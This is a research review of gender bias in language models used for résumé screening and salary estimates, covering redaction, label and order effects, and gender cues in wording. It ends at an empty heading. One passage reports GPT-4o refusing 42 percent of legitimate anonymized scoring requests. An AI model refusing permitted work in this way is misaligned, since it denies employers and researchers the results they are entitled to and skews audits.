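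In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and other models when they used simple hiring prompts with an instruction not to discriminate. They then added details such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. With these changes, gaps in interview rates by race or gender reached up to 12 percentage points, and any gender gaps favored women. An audit with a simple prompt may therefore miss a preference that would appear with an employer's longer prompt. This helps explain why some audits find larger gaps than others, but not why some find a preference for men.

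The preference for women can reverse when models are asked about pay. In the experiment by Gerszberg and colleagues, on older models, women received more job offers than men with the same résumés, but most models offered women lower pay. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reports a similar gap in salary advice from four newer models, which recommended $5,820 more for men on average, with differences from $1,594 to $15,915 depending on the model. All four also suggested wider negotiating ranges for men.

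Two of the four were GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gender gap in the interview decisions that Gao and colleagues collected, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored women higher on the Japanese résumés of Hoffstedde and colleagues. The studies differ in their résumés and prompts as well as the task, but the results still make it hard to describe a model as simply favoring women or men. One possible reason for the difference is that a model treats a salary question partly as a request to predict market pay, which is higher for men. None of these experiments tests that explanation.

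Results for advice about other people may resemble those for pay more than those for screening. *What's in a Name?* (2024) asked GPT-4 for advice about named people in various situations, and the answers disadvantaged women, especially Black women. In An and colleagues' study, by contrast, Black women received the highest résumé scores.

The evidence on occupation is good, because Cruz and colleagues changed the job while keeping the model, country and method the same. In their data, the job had a large effect on the size of the preference and much less on its direction. An and colleagues similarly found that women scored higher whether a job's share of female workers was above or below the median. Gaebler and colleagues' result is more limited, because they studied only teachers, and teaching had the largest gap of the six jobs in Mexico.

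Whether the country affects the preference for women is mostly conjecture. GPT-4o favored women on American résumés in An and colleagues' study, on Japanese résumés in Hoffstedde and colleagues' study, and in five of six jobs in Mexico, which suggests that its preference is not limited to American applications. Within the United States, An and colleagues found a larger preference for women among applicants from California and New York than among those from Florida, Georgia and Texas. They call this only suggestive evidence of a political influence because they had just five states. India might differ from these places, but the Indian audit also used other models and supplied no CVs. To isolate the country's effect, a researcher would have to give one model equivalent applications for the same job in several countries.

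## Experiments that compare visible and hidden gender

Measuring the effect of hiding gender requires giving a model the same applications with and without gender cues, and only a handful of published experiments do this. When redaction makes the men's and women's applications identical, the preference for women necessarily disappears. None of the experiments shows full redaction turning a preference for men into one for women. A few results look like a shift toward women, but label bias, position bias, they/them pronouns or small samples could explain most of them.

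### Choosing between two CVs

Rozado ran the largest of these comparisons. Thirteen language models wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 occupations, with instructions to leave names and gender cues out of the CVs. Then 22 models compared pairs of CVs from the same occupation, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and saw each pair again with the names swapped. Each model judged 700 pairs twice, for a total of 30,800 decisions. About 0.4 percent were unusable, for example because the model refused to choose.

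The models chose the woman in 56.9 percent of decisions, and each of the 22 significantly favored women. Women were chosen more often in all 70 occupations, although the difference for carpenters could be due to chance. They tended to do better in occupations that already employ many women (the correlation was 0.48), much as Cruz and colleagues found in Mexico. When Rozado added a line stating each candidate's gender, the women's share rose to 58.9 percent. Only five of the 220 first names could easily belong to either sex, so the line added little information beyond the names. The line probably gave gender more weight by making it more prominent.

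One test replaced names with letters, labeling every man "Candidate A" and every woman "Candidate B". The models chose A in 52.3 percent of decisions, with 12 of the 22 models significantly favoring A and two favoring B. When the letters alternated between men and women, no model significantly favored either sex.

Rozado calls the alternating version a sanity check. Each CV was used once as the man's and once as the woman's, so when the letters alternated, nothing in the prompt was related to gender and parity was bound to follow. The test can't show whether models treat an anonymous candidate like a woman. That would require a model to choose between an anonymous CV and one with a man's name, a comparison Rozado did not make.

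### How labels and order can imitate a shift toward women

If Rozado had reversed the letters, so that every woman was A, the same bias toward A would have looked like a preference for women. The table shows how the conclusion depends on the labels.

| What the model sees | Women chosen | Apparent gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 56.9% | +13.8 points |
| Letters, men always A | 47.7% | −4.6 points |
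| Letters, women always A (hypothetical) | 52.3% | +4.6 points |
| Letters alternating | about 50% | about 0 |

The models had no information about gender in either the second or the third row. A researcher who tried only the third row would wrongly report that a preference for women survives anonymization at a third of its original size, and one who tried only the second would wrongly report that anonymization turns it into a preference for men.

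Rozado suggests that the letters may imply a ranking, because A comes before B, and recommends testing labels with no natural order. That might help, but any pair of labels could bias the choice. Swapping the labels between the two CVs is safer, because it cancels this bias whatever its cause.

Position bias is a bigger problem. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5 percent of the time, and this preference was significant in 21 of the 22 models. The exception, a Gemini model built to reason before answering, preferred the candidate listed second.

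If the preferences for women and for the first position simply add, the models choose a woman about 70 percent of the time when she comes first and about 43 percent of the time when she comes second. In this example, the models prefer women when they can see gender and have no gender preference when they cannot. But an auditor might list the man first in every pair while names are visible, and the redaction software might then re-sort the files so that the woman happens to come first in every redacted pair. The women's share would then rise from 43 percent to 63.5 percent, and the models would appear to switch from favoring men to favoring women.

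Swapping the order prevents this error. An employer with hundreds of applicants can shuffle them instead, so that the order doesn't systematically favor one sex. Shuffling doesn't make individual decisions fairer, though, because whoever comes first still has an undeserved advantage.

### Scores and forced choices

Rozado also asked the models to score each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women scored higher on average, but by only 0.09 standard deviations, and the difference was not significant for any single model. Removing the names would therefore have changed very little for an employer who used these scores, although it removed a gap of nearly 14 percentage points when the models had to choose between candidates.

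The similar quality of the CVs in each pair helps to explain the contrast. Suppose a model gives the woman a 52 percent probability of being the better candidate in each of 100 evenly matched pairs. It will choose about 52 women if it picks answers at random according to those probabilities, but 100 if it always gives the more probable answer. The effect is usually much weaker in real comparisons because qualifications settle many of them, but a slight preference can still decide every near tie. Rozado points out that finalists for a job are often this closely matched.

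*When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) measured this kind of amplification in decision models. These are language models that return a probability for each permitted answer so that software can act on the most probable one. In one test, the models predicted whether a girl or a boy had written a child's phrase that contained no clue to gender. The model clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59, but when its top answer was either "girl" or "boy", it was "girl" 89 percent of the time.

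The effect on decisions about people was smaller. Havinga gave six models 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan or a visa, and changed only the person's gender, age and race. Five of the models gave women a significantly higher probability of the favorable answer, but the average difference was at most 1.5 percentage points. Changing a man to a woman changed the final answer in 1 to 3.5 percent of pairs. These were not tests of hiring, and gender was always visible, so the results are better evidence about the mechanism than about the size of any preference in recruitment.

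Rozado's data allow a weak test of the same explanation. If choosing the most probable answer enlarges a preference, models should favor women more at low temperatures, where they pick that answer more consistently. The women's share tended to fall as temperature rose (correlation −0.37), but the relationship was not statistically significant.

### Deleting the name or telling the model to ignore it

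An employer who wants to neutralize gender can delete the names or tell the model to disregard them. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested both methods on the same applications. They took 60 American résumés from the JobFair collection, half from finance and half from healthcare, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert them to the standard Japanese format. They used each résumé to apply for a high-status job and a clerical or lower-status one, either finance manager and secretary or doctor and nurse. They submitted every application under each of 12 men's and 12 women's first names, all with the surname Sato, to five models in three conditions, for a total of 43,200 requests.

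With names visible, women scored 0.162 points higher than men (95 percent confidence interval 0.121 to 0.203). The standardized gap (d_z) was 0.38 for GPT-4o, 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3. For Llama 3.3 70B it was 0.07 and not significant. The gap varied little by type of job. Women scored 0.14 points higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, although men hold most management positions in Japan.

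Women still led by 0.137 points when the models were instructed to disregard names and gender. After adjusting for differences between résumés, models and names, Hoffstedde and colleagues estimated that the instruction reduced the gap by 0.023 points. The confidence interval ran from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021, so the instruction may have had no effect or may have removed as much as two-fifths of the gap. The standardized gap fell somewhat for GPT-4o and Gemini but rose for Llama, from 0.07 to 0.13, and became significant. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one wording, and the evidence on other instructions is mixed.

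In this part of the analysis, which leaves out GPT-4o, women led by 0.139 points when names were visible. Deleting the names removed almost all of that lead, reducing it by 0.135 points (confidence interval 0.088 to 0.183). The interval includes 0.139, so the result is consistent with the lead disappearing entirely.

The design guaranteed this result because the filter made the two texts in each matched pair identical. The experiment does show that the filter caught every name, and that deleting the name worked on the same résumés where asking the model to ignore it failed.

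Hoffstedde and colleagues had to exclude GPT-4o because it refused 42 percent of the requests in which the placeholder replaced the name. They attribute the refusals to a conflict between the model's safety filter and the placeholder, which marked the applicant as a private person. The refusals were not random, so comparing only the applications that GPT-4o scored could have been misleading.

Anonymity alone probably did not cause the refusals, because Rozado also tested GPT-4o, and it chose between "Candidate A" and "Candidate B". A plain applicant number might therefore have worked better than the placeholder, but the two experiments used different languages and tasks, and neither tested this directly. If an employer's software treated a missing score as a rejection, it would have discarded about two in five applicants at this stage, regardless of gender.

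### Where a neutral profile ranks

Wang and colleagues made female, male and neutral versions of each résumé in their 2024 study, changing only the gender line. Comparing the versions' scores can show whether models treat a neutral application more like a woman's or a man's. Ten models, all now several generations old, scored 300 résumés from healthcare, finance and construction from 0 to 10. Seven of the models significantly favored women in at least one industry. The table gives the average scores across the three industries.

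| Model | Woman | Neutral | Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.35 | 8.36 | 8.05 |
| GPT-4 | 8.35 | 8.27 | 8.21 |
| GPT-4o | 8.20 | 7.75 | 7.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.07 | 7.77 | 7.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.21 | 6.81 | 6.93 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.58 | 8.52 | 8.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.59 | 8.54 | 8.54 |
| Mistral Large | 8.70 | 8.59 | 8.60 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.29 | 8.19 | 8.12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 8.41 | 8.33 | 8.32 |

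Only GPT-3.5 scored the neutral version like the woman's. The other nine models scored it closer to the man's, including GPT-4o and the two Gemini models, which scored it clearly below both gendered versions. Wang and colleagues also ranked the three versions of each résumé by score, with ties sharing a rank. Across the 30 combinations of model and industry, the neutral version had the worst average rank in 18, the middle rank in 11, and the best rank in one, GPT-3.5 in finance.

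The same preference for women can thus result from different behavior. Compared with applications that didn't state a gender, GPT-3.5 scored men lower, while GPT-4o scored women higher. A man who removed the gender line from his application would have gained 0.30 points with GPT-3.5 but lost 0.12 with GPT-4o. A woman who removed hers would have lost 0.45 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with GPT-3.5.

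Oddly, leaving out the gender line lowered the score below those of both gendered versions. The wording of the prompt may be responsible, because the models had to rate "the sufficiency of the information" that made the applicant suitable for the job. The neutral version contained slightly less information, though nothing relevant was missing. Wang and colleagues did not include a version with an irrelevant line in place of the gender line, so this explanation remains a guess.

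The researchers tested whether the preference for women depends on how much the model knows about the candidate. A model might use gender to guess at qualifications that a short résumé does not mention, in which case the preference should change as the résumé gets longer. They cut each résumé to about 10, 40 and 60 percent of its content, and for eight of the ten models the preference did not change significantly. This suggests a fixed preference attached to the gender line, but the evidence is weaker because the test for significance was strict enough to miss real changes. Because they ran about 100 tests, the researchers required a p-value below 0.0005, which GPT-4o narrowly missed at 0.0012.

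The Japanese experiment allows a similar comparison for newer models. Hoffstedde and colleagues estimated the effect of having a name at all, separately from the women's advantage, and found it to be almost zero (−0.004 points). If men are the reference group in that calculation, as is conventional, the redacted résumés scored about the same as the men's. Redaction would then have closed the gap by removing a bonus for women's names, without changing men's scores. This again suggests that models do not treat a neutral profile like a woman's.

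A model might also treat a neutral profile like a woman's if it assumed that the candidate was a woman. Havinga's test with children's phrases offers a little evidence about such assumptions. When the models had to choose among girl, boy and non-binary, clef-flash answered "girl" 85 percent of the time and granite-switch 82 percent, while Jev most often answered "non-binary". But when "can't tell" was among the options, four of the six models chose it for every phrase without a gender cue. Recruiters' prompts don't normally ask the model to name the applicant's gender, so a default that appears when the model is forced to choose may have no effect on hiring. Children's phrases are also very different from résumés, which often include hobbies and activities. Tan and colleagues found that models can infer gender from these details.

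### They/them pronouns as a neutral profile

Gerszberg and colleagues compared they/them profiles with women's and men's profiles, using 120 real résumés from 24 fields. They tested seven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. They asked the models separate questions about how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire the candidate and what salary to offer.

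The models were 14.46 percent more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, so if they hired 50 percent of the men, they would hire about 57 percent of the women. The pay gap against women was under 3 cents on the dollar overall, but it reached 11 cents for the Mistral model in consulting. Since the models answered each question without seeing their other answers, they cannot have lowered women's salaries to compensate for hiring more of them.

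The they/them results showed no consistent pattern in hiring. Llama 2 7B and Mistral offered they/them candidates less than men, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B offered them more. The qualification ratings showed a clearer pattern, which is the best evidence that a supposedly neutral profile can resemble a woman's. In 28 comparisons, covering seven models under four prompts, the they/them ratings differed significantly from the women's only once, but from the men's 21 times.

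However, the models may have rated these candidates highly because they assumed the candidates were non-binary. In Havinga's decision task, which stated each person's gender, non-binary people's advantage over men was about as large as women's, or larger. One model gave non-binary people an advantage of 0.21 on the log-odds scale, while no model gave women an advantage above 0.10. Every application in the experiment by Gerszberg and colleagues included either a gendered name or pronouns, so the experiment cannot show what happens when the model has no gender information.

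Displaying pronouns can also help a candidate, whatever the pronouns are. Rozado gave one candidate in each pair pronouns that matched the name, then switched them to the other candidate. The models chose the candidate with pronouns 53.0 percent of the time. The advantage applied to both women and men and was significant for 17 of the 22 models. This effect does not distort the experiment with they/them profiles, because the women and men with unisex names had pronouns too, but it would distort a comparison between a they/them profile and an ordinary application without pronouns.

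Gerszberg and colleagues also tried asking the models to explain their answers and adding a sentence to the prompt about upholding the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by judging candidates fairly. Neither change reliably reduced bias, alone or combined. Asking for an explanation mainly made the models more selective. It reduced the likelihood of hiring by 15 percent with gendered names and 26 percent with pronouns, or by 40 and 34 percent, respectively, when combined with the values sentence.

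The values sentence may even have drawn attention to gender. With the original prompt, GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference in hiring among she/her, he/him and they/them candidates (p = 0.26). With the sentence added, the difference was highly significant, with a p-value far below one in a trillion. But p-values indicate how confidently one can rule out chance, not how large a gap is. The paper's main measure of bias has the same problem. It is based on one minus the p-value, so it rises with the number of requests and is the same whichever gender the model prefers.

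Hiding candidates' names may well leave men with higher salary estimates. Keita and colleagues found that men's versions of 2,484 résumés received estimates 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher than women's, across all five models and both recruiter roles they assigned. On 300 résumés, they varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Deleting them would probably leave the rest of the gap, although the researchers did not run a redacted version.

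### An apparent reversal in software hiring

In a small audit, *What Does a Software Engineer Look Like?*, Bano, Gunatilake and Hoda (2025) report that neutral profiles moved a model's choices toward women. They had GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot each generate 50 short profiles of software engineers, then copied each profile with the gender changed, for a total of 100 gendered profiles per model. They also made 50 neutral profiles per model by replacing names with codes such as P1 and P2 and using they/them pronouns. For each of four jobs, from junior to lead engineer, each model then picked its top five candidates and a first choice among them.

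The table shows how many of the 20 places on the four lists went to women. For the neutral profiles, a place counts as a woman's if the profile described a woman before the names and pronouns were changed.

| Model | Gender visible | Gender hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Copilot | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

GPT-4 chose more men than women when gender was visible, and more women than men when it was hidden. The share of women among its favorites also rose, from one in four to three in four. Bano and colleagues describe this as a shift towards female candidates.

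The numbers are much too small to establish an effect. If each place were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time. A difference as large as that between 8 and 13 would arise by chance in about one in five such experiments. These figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because the same profile could appear on several lists, so the 20 places were not independent. Copilot's choices, meanwhile, shifted slightly toward men.

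The two pools also differed in how their gender balance was set. The gendered pool was exactly half women because every profile had a copy with the opposite gender. The neutral pool had no such copies, so its balance depended on the genders in the profiles that the researchers converted. If 30 of the 50 had been women, random selection would have filled an average of 12 out of 20 places with women, close to the 13 that GPT-4 chose.

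The candidates' qualifications and order could also have affected the result. Bano and colleagues judged that GPT-4 had passed over better-qualified candidates in three of its four neutral lists, so something other than merit influenced its choices, but the results don't show whether it was gender. Copilot always named the first candidate on its own list as the best. When gender was visible, that candidate was a woman for all four jobs, even though most of the people on its lists were men.

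The pictures in the same study do not support the idea that GPT-4 imagined the neutral candidates as women. When Bano and colleagues asked it to illustrate the neutral candidates it had selected, it produced only men. GPT-4 relied on a separate image generator, DALL-E 3, so the pictures may reflect that system more than how GPT-4 read the profiles.

A genuine reversal would also require a model that rates applications lower when they have women's names. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the model most likely to do this is GPT-3.5-turbo, which favored men by 1.92 percentage points. Hiding names could make that model prefer women if the rest of their applications were strong enough, but the audit compared only applications with visible gender.

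The evidence that a preference for women can persist after names and pronouns are removed is also limited. It comes mainly from the original teaching applications that Gaebler and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5, where removing them changed women's lead in top ratings little. A persistent preference could explain this result, but so could slightly better qualifications among the women in that pool.

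## What models can still infer after gender is removed

The two versions of each matched Japanese résumé differed only in the name, so deleting it left nothing that could reveal gender. Real applications without names still contain hobbies, activities and the applicant's own wording. The effect of these details on hiring depends on whether a model can infer gender from them and which candidates that inference helps.

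Models can often infer gender from text that looks neutral, in some experiments almost perfectly. It is less clear who benefits, but the remaining cues favored men more often than women in the experiments that measured this. This is evidence against the idea that gender-neutral profiles generally shift models' preferences toward women.

### Telltale words in German résumés

A language model can put gender into a résumé it writes even when the applicant's name is its only clue. Leininger and colleagues tested this in German, where many job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. From a job-matching platform, they took 30 profiles that listed skills and preferences but no name, age or gender. They paired each profile with the same 40 names, ten for each combination of gender and German or Turkish origin, so the women and men had the same qualifications. Each model wrote a résumé for every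 pair, 1,200 in total.

The researchers then removed gender again by deleting the personal details, taking names out of the rest of the text and merging the male and female forms of words. *Beraterin*, a female consultant, became *Berater*, and both *Kaufmann* (salesman) and *Kauffrau* (saleswoman) became *Kauf-mann/-frau*.

To find out whether any trace of gender remained, they trained a classifier, a statistical program that learns to predict a label from examples. This one ignores word order and turns each résumé into a list of word weights, using a formula called TF-IDF:

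weight = (times the word occurs in the résumé) × (log(N / n) + 1)

Here N is the total number of résumés and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose *Fachkraft*, which means "specialist", occurs twice in one résumé and appears in 300 of the 1,200. Its weight in that résumé is 2 × (log 4 + 1), or about 4.8. A word that appears in every résumé gets a weight of 1 per occurrence, because its presence doesn't help distinguish one candidate from another.

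The classifier multiplies each weight x by a coefficient b, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(man) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Words with positive coefficients predict a man, and words with negative coefficients predict a woman. During training, a penalty on large coefficients pushes most of them to exactly zero, so the classifier relies on only a handful of words, which the researchers could read off. They trained it on 80 percent of the profiles, tested it on the rest and repeated the process with 30 different splits. Because the test profiles were not used in training, the classifier could not succeed by memorizing candidates.

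The table gives the average results. Guessing would score 0.50 on both measures.

| Model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.877 | 0.915 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.825 | 0.900 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.687 | 0.686 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.670 | 0.754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.636 | 0.683 |

*Fachkraft* was the strongest clue, even though it can refer to a man or a woman and German writers often choose it to avoid a gendered title. It pointed to a woman in all 30 splits for Gemini, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B. For Gemini, using the word one standard deviation more than average cut the estimated odds that the résumé was a man's by nearly four-fifths. The words that pointed to men were *Profi* ("pro") for Gemini and the merged form *Fach-mann/-frau* for GPT-4o-mini, presumably because GPT-4o-mini had written *Fachmann* for many of the men.

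The merging step did not remove this difference. It combined *Fachmann* with *Fachfrau*, but the models mostly used *Fachmann* or *Profi* for men and *Fachkraft* for women. Mapping all of these to one word would remove the strongest clue. Leininger and colleagues recommend neutralizing such word choices, but they did not test how much gender information would remain.

The models did not give women and men broadly different styles. The researchers compared the résumés with established lists of caring and assertive words and found no consistent gender pattern across models. Only Qwen3-8B showed some sign of a stereotype, with *Sport* and *ergebnisorientiert* ("goal-oriented") pointing to men. Origin was much harder to recover than gender. Classifiers scored between 0.50 and 0.57 at telling German from Turkish names.

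These figures measure leakage, and no model in the study made a hiring decision. The figures also do not show how accurately a screening model would guess gender, which the leakage formula requires. The classifier learned to associate *Fachkraft* with women from 960 labeled résumés in each split. A screening model does not receive this training and may not make the same association. But it can use context and word order, which the classifier ignores, so its guesses could be better or worse than the classifier's.

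The leak arose because the writing model had the applicant's name. Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants can reduce the risk by leaving their names out of the prompt. Similarly, an employer that uses an LLM to summarize applications before another model scores them could prevent this kind of leak by deleting names before the first model reads the applications, since deleting them from the finished summaries may be too late.

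### Hobbies and activities in Singapore

Tan and colleagues tested whether models could infer gender and whether the cues changed which candidates fared better. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one résumé without demographic cues for each of 100 Singapore job descriptions. The researchers had it give every candidate a small weakness, such as a missing secondary skill, so that scores could rise as well as fall.

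They then added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. For example, a man's résumé might mention a robotics club and building custom PCs, while a woman's might mention baking pastries. Each combination of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian) and two genders had five versions of the section. Including the original, each job had 41 résumés with the same work experience and qualifications, for a total of 4,100.

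The researchers asked models to identify each candidate's gender and measured success with F1, which combines precision and recall. For women, precision is the share of candidates labeled as women who really are women, and recall is the share of all the women that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model labels 50 candidates as women and is right about 40 of them, its precision is 0.8. If the pool contains 80 women, the model's recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. Tan and colleagues averaged the F1 for women with the F1 for men. In a balanced pool, random guessing gives an average of about 0.5 and perfect classification gives 1. A model that labels everyone a man gets 0.33, because its F1 for women is zero.

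The table shows how the score of one model, Gemini 3 Flash, changed as the researchers added information.

| Information added to the résumé | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.472 |
| Languages | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies | 0.980 |

With everything included, the models tested scored between 0.911 and 0.980, and human volunteers scored 0.96. Adding activities raised F1 the most, but this may overstate their importance relative to hobbies because the researchers added activities before hobbies. F1 was already 0.861 when they added hobbies, so hobbies could raise it by at most 0.139.

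Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped cues and gave every candidate a full set, so an ordinary résumé would probably reveal less. Their results show what a model can infer from strong cues and how it responds to them, but not how often real applicants include them.

To find out who benefited, the researchers had 18 models score every résumé from 1 to 100. For each job, they identified the top-scoring résumés, including ties, and ranked the eight demographic groups by how often their résumés were among them. Résumés with male cues ranked above those with female cues in all four ethnic groups, by 0.79 to 1.15 places.

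When models compared a résumé containing the extra section with the original, résumés with male cues did better than those with female cues for Chinese and Caucasian candidates, but worse for Indian and Malay candidates. Ethnicity had a larger effect than gender in both tests. On average, only about 6 percentage points separated the best group from the worst, so the gender gap within any one ethnic group was probably small.

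Models may prefer a robotics club to baking because the club suggests technical skill, without inferring gender. Tan and colleagues argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, since the groups ranked in a similar order for jobs dominated by men, jobs dominated by women and neutral jobs. That is reasonable evidence, although an employer might value problem-solving in almost any job. Their other check changed only the languages a candidate spoke, so it bears on ethnicity, not gender. Whatever the reason, the cues left after redaction favored men when models scored candidates.

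This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models still favor women when applications are redacted. Many models favor women when they can see names. If a model identified gender correctly 98 percent of the time and treated its guess like a stated gender, the leakage formula implies that 96 percent of the direct effect would remain. Résumés with female cues should then have done well, but they ranked lower when models scored them.

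Models may respond less to a gender they infer than to one stated in the résumé. Or they may respond equally to both, but prefer male-coded activities strongly enough to outweigh their preference for women. Adding names to the marked résumés would help to separate these explanations. If a woman's name still raised the score of a résumé that already pointed clearly to a woman, the model would not have been treating the inferred gender like a stated one.

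### Wording and salary estimates

An applicant's wording can matter more than their name. The clearest evidence is the crossed part of the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, which varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The original versions presented the same HR administrator either as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and people manager, or as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and technical lead.

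An invented example shows how testing all four combinations separates the two effects:

| | Female-coded wording | Male-coded wording |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's name, title and pronouns | $80,000 | $81,500 |
| Man's name, title and pronouns | $81,000 | $82,500 |

Changing the name, title and pronouns adds $1,000 in either column, and changing the wording adds $1,500 in either row. The two effects sum to $2,500, the difference between the fully female and fully male versions. When the effect of the wording depends on the name, Keita and colleagues average it over both names and average the name effect over both kinds of wording, so the two averages always sum to the full difference.

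The study tested each of four models in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior HR expert with fairness training. The next table shows the results as percentages of the average estimate for the original female versions. Positive numbers favor men, and an asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| Model and role | Name, title and pronouns | Wording | Full difference |
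|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41* | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | −0.19* | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | +0.45* | +1.51 | +1.96 |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Llama, senior expert | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, senior expert | +0.47* | +2.85 | +3.32 |

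Deleting the name, title and pronouns should leave roughly the effect shown in the wording column, provided the wording influences the model in the same way without them. Men would then stay ahead in all eight rows. With DeepSeek as the recruiter, their lead would fall from 2.50 to 1.03 percent. With GPT-4o-mini as the recruiter, it might grow from 0.62 to 1.03 percent because the explicit cues slightly favored women, although the effect of those cues was too uncertain to rule out zero.

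The wording column probably exaggerates the gap an employer would see, because every male version used male-coded wording and every female version used female-coded wording. If 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women in a real pool wrote in the male-coded style, the gap would be only a fifth as large, or about 0.5 percent for Mistral as a recruiter. A language model generated the phrases, and the researchers did not check with human raters how they come across. "Technical lead" may suggest a more senior job than "people manager", in which case part of the effect comes from apparent seniority.

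Names still matter when the prompt draws attention to them. In the main experiment, Keita and colleagues also asked the models for a salary "based on the name only", while still supplying the whole résumé. The gap grew in eight of the ten combinations of model and role. For DeepSeek as a recruiter, it rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent. Redaction would prevent a badly written prompt from having this effect, even if it left the wording untouched.

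Gendered wording also carried over into the models' written recommendations. With the name held fixed, replacing female-coded with male-coded wording lowered the share of warm adjectives in recruiter recommendations by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 5.3 points for Mistral. Much of this difference came from the models repeating words the researchers had inserted. After the researchers removed those words, the difference was no longer significant for GPT-4o-mini and fell to 2.1 points for Mistral. An employer who gives such recommendations to a hiring manager may therefore also pass on proxy cues for gender, even if no names appear.

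Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, similarly found that the wording of a request for help with professional writing affected the response, but the name at the end of the prompt did not. Four models wrote shorter, less formal and less sophisticated documents when the prompt included features more common in women's language, such as hedges, tag questions and references to a group.

This suggests that a woman who asks a model for help with a cover letter could receive a weaker draft, although the study did not test hiring. Redacting her name later would not improve the letter. Field also found that models process these features in their early layers, entangled with other features of language, which makes the effect hard to remove afterward.

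### Ninety-eight occupations and a near-zero average

A larger study, *Automating inequality?*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026 and examined gender in both résumé writing and screening. Elass (2024) had registered the plan in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. The plan had three conditions, in which the model's input identified the job seeker as a woman, identified them as a man, or gave no information about gender.

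In the baseline experiment, six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), a classifier identified the assigned gender with 81 percent accuracy after the researchers had removed direct references to it. This is close to the German result for GPT-4o-mini, although these résumés were in English, so this kind of leakage does not require grammatical gender. More specific information about education and experience reduced some of the differences in the generated résumés, perhaps because the models had less to invent.

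The average gender gap in screening scores was close to zero, but within individual occupations the models penalized whichever gender is in the minority. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, summarizes this pattern in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions to the study.

In the most segregated occupations, the difference was about 2.7 percent of the score. Where women make up less than 10 percent of the workforce, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. The gap in recommended salary averaged 1.6 percent, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. Carrasco Farré notes that this is far below the real pay gap, but a small difference can add up when software applies it to thousands of applications.

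These screening gaps seem to come mainly from applications that signaled gender through a statement or a name, so they are better evidence of the direct effect of signaling gender than of what happens when a résumé is redacted. Bot Mutiny reports that the two signals did not always produce the same pattern.

As a rough estimate, the leakage formula implies that 62 percent of the 4.8-point penalty, or about 3 points, would survive redaction if a screening model guessed gender as accurately as the classifier and acted fully on its guesses. In occupations where the models favor women, the same process would preserve part of women's advantage, so leakage can have opposite effects for a truck driver and a nurse screened by the same model.

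Carrasco Farré suggests that the near-zero average explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. This is probably partly right, and it fits the preference for women in Gaebler and colleagues' audit of teachers. But in Rozado's experiment the models favored women in all 70 occupations, so the choice of jobs cannot explain all the disagreement. Differences between models, résumés and tasks must matter too.

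Asking the models to be neutral had almost no effect in the PNAS study, much like the instruction that Hoffstedde and colleagues tried in Japanese. Asking them to favor women changed scores by more than 20 percent, as SMC España reports. Since the models could respond to an instruction about gender, it is odd that the neutral one did so little. One possible reason is that an instruction to favor women specifies which way to move the score, whereas an instruction to be neutral helps only if the model can identify its own bias.

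### The gender a model assumes when none is given

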